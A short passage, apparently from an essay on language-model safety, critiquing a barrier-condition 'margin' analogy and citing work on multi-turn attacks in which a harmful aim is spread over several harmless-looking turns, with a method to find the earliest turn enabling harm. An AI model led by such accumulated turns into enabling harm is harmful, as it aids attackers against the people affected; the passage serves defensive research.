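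The margin is the weakest part of the analogy. Miyaoka and Inoue compare the difficulty of designing one to that of building a good *reward model*, the network that scores a language model's answers when developers train it on human preferences. A barrier condition therefore doesn't solve the problem of defining harmful text. In dialogue, the margin also has to account for what earlier replies have revealed. *One Turn Too Late* describes attackers who spread a harmful aim over several harmless-looking turns. Its method looks for the earliest turn at which the next reply, combined with everything before it, would be enough to enable harm. A margin calculated separately for each reply would miss this accumulation.
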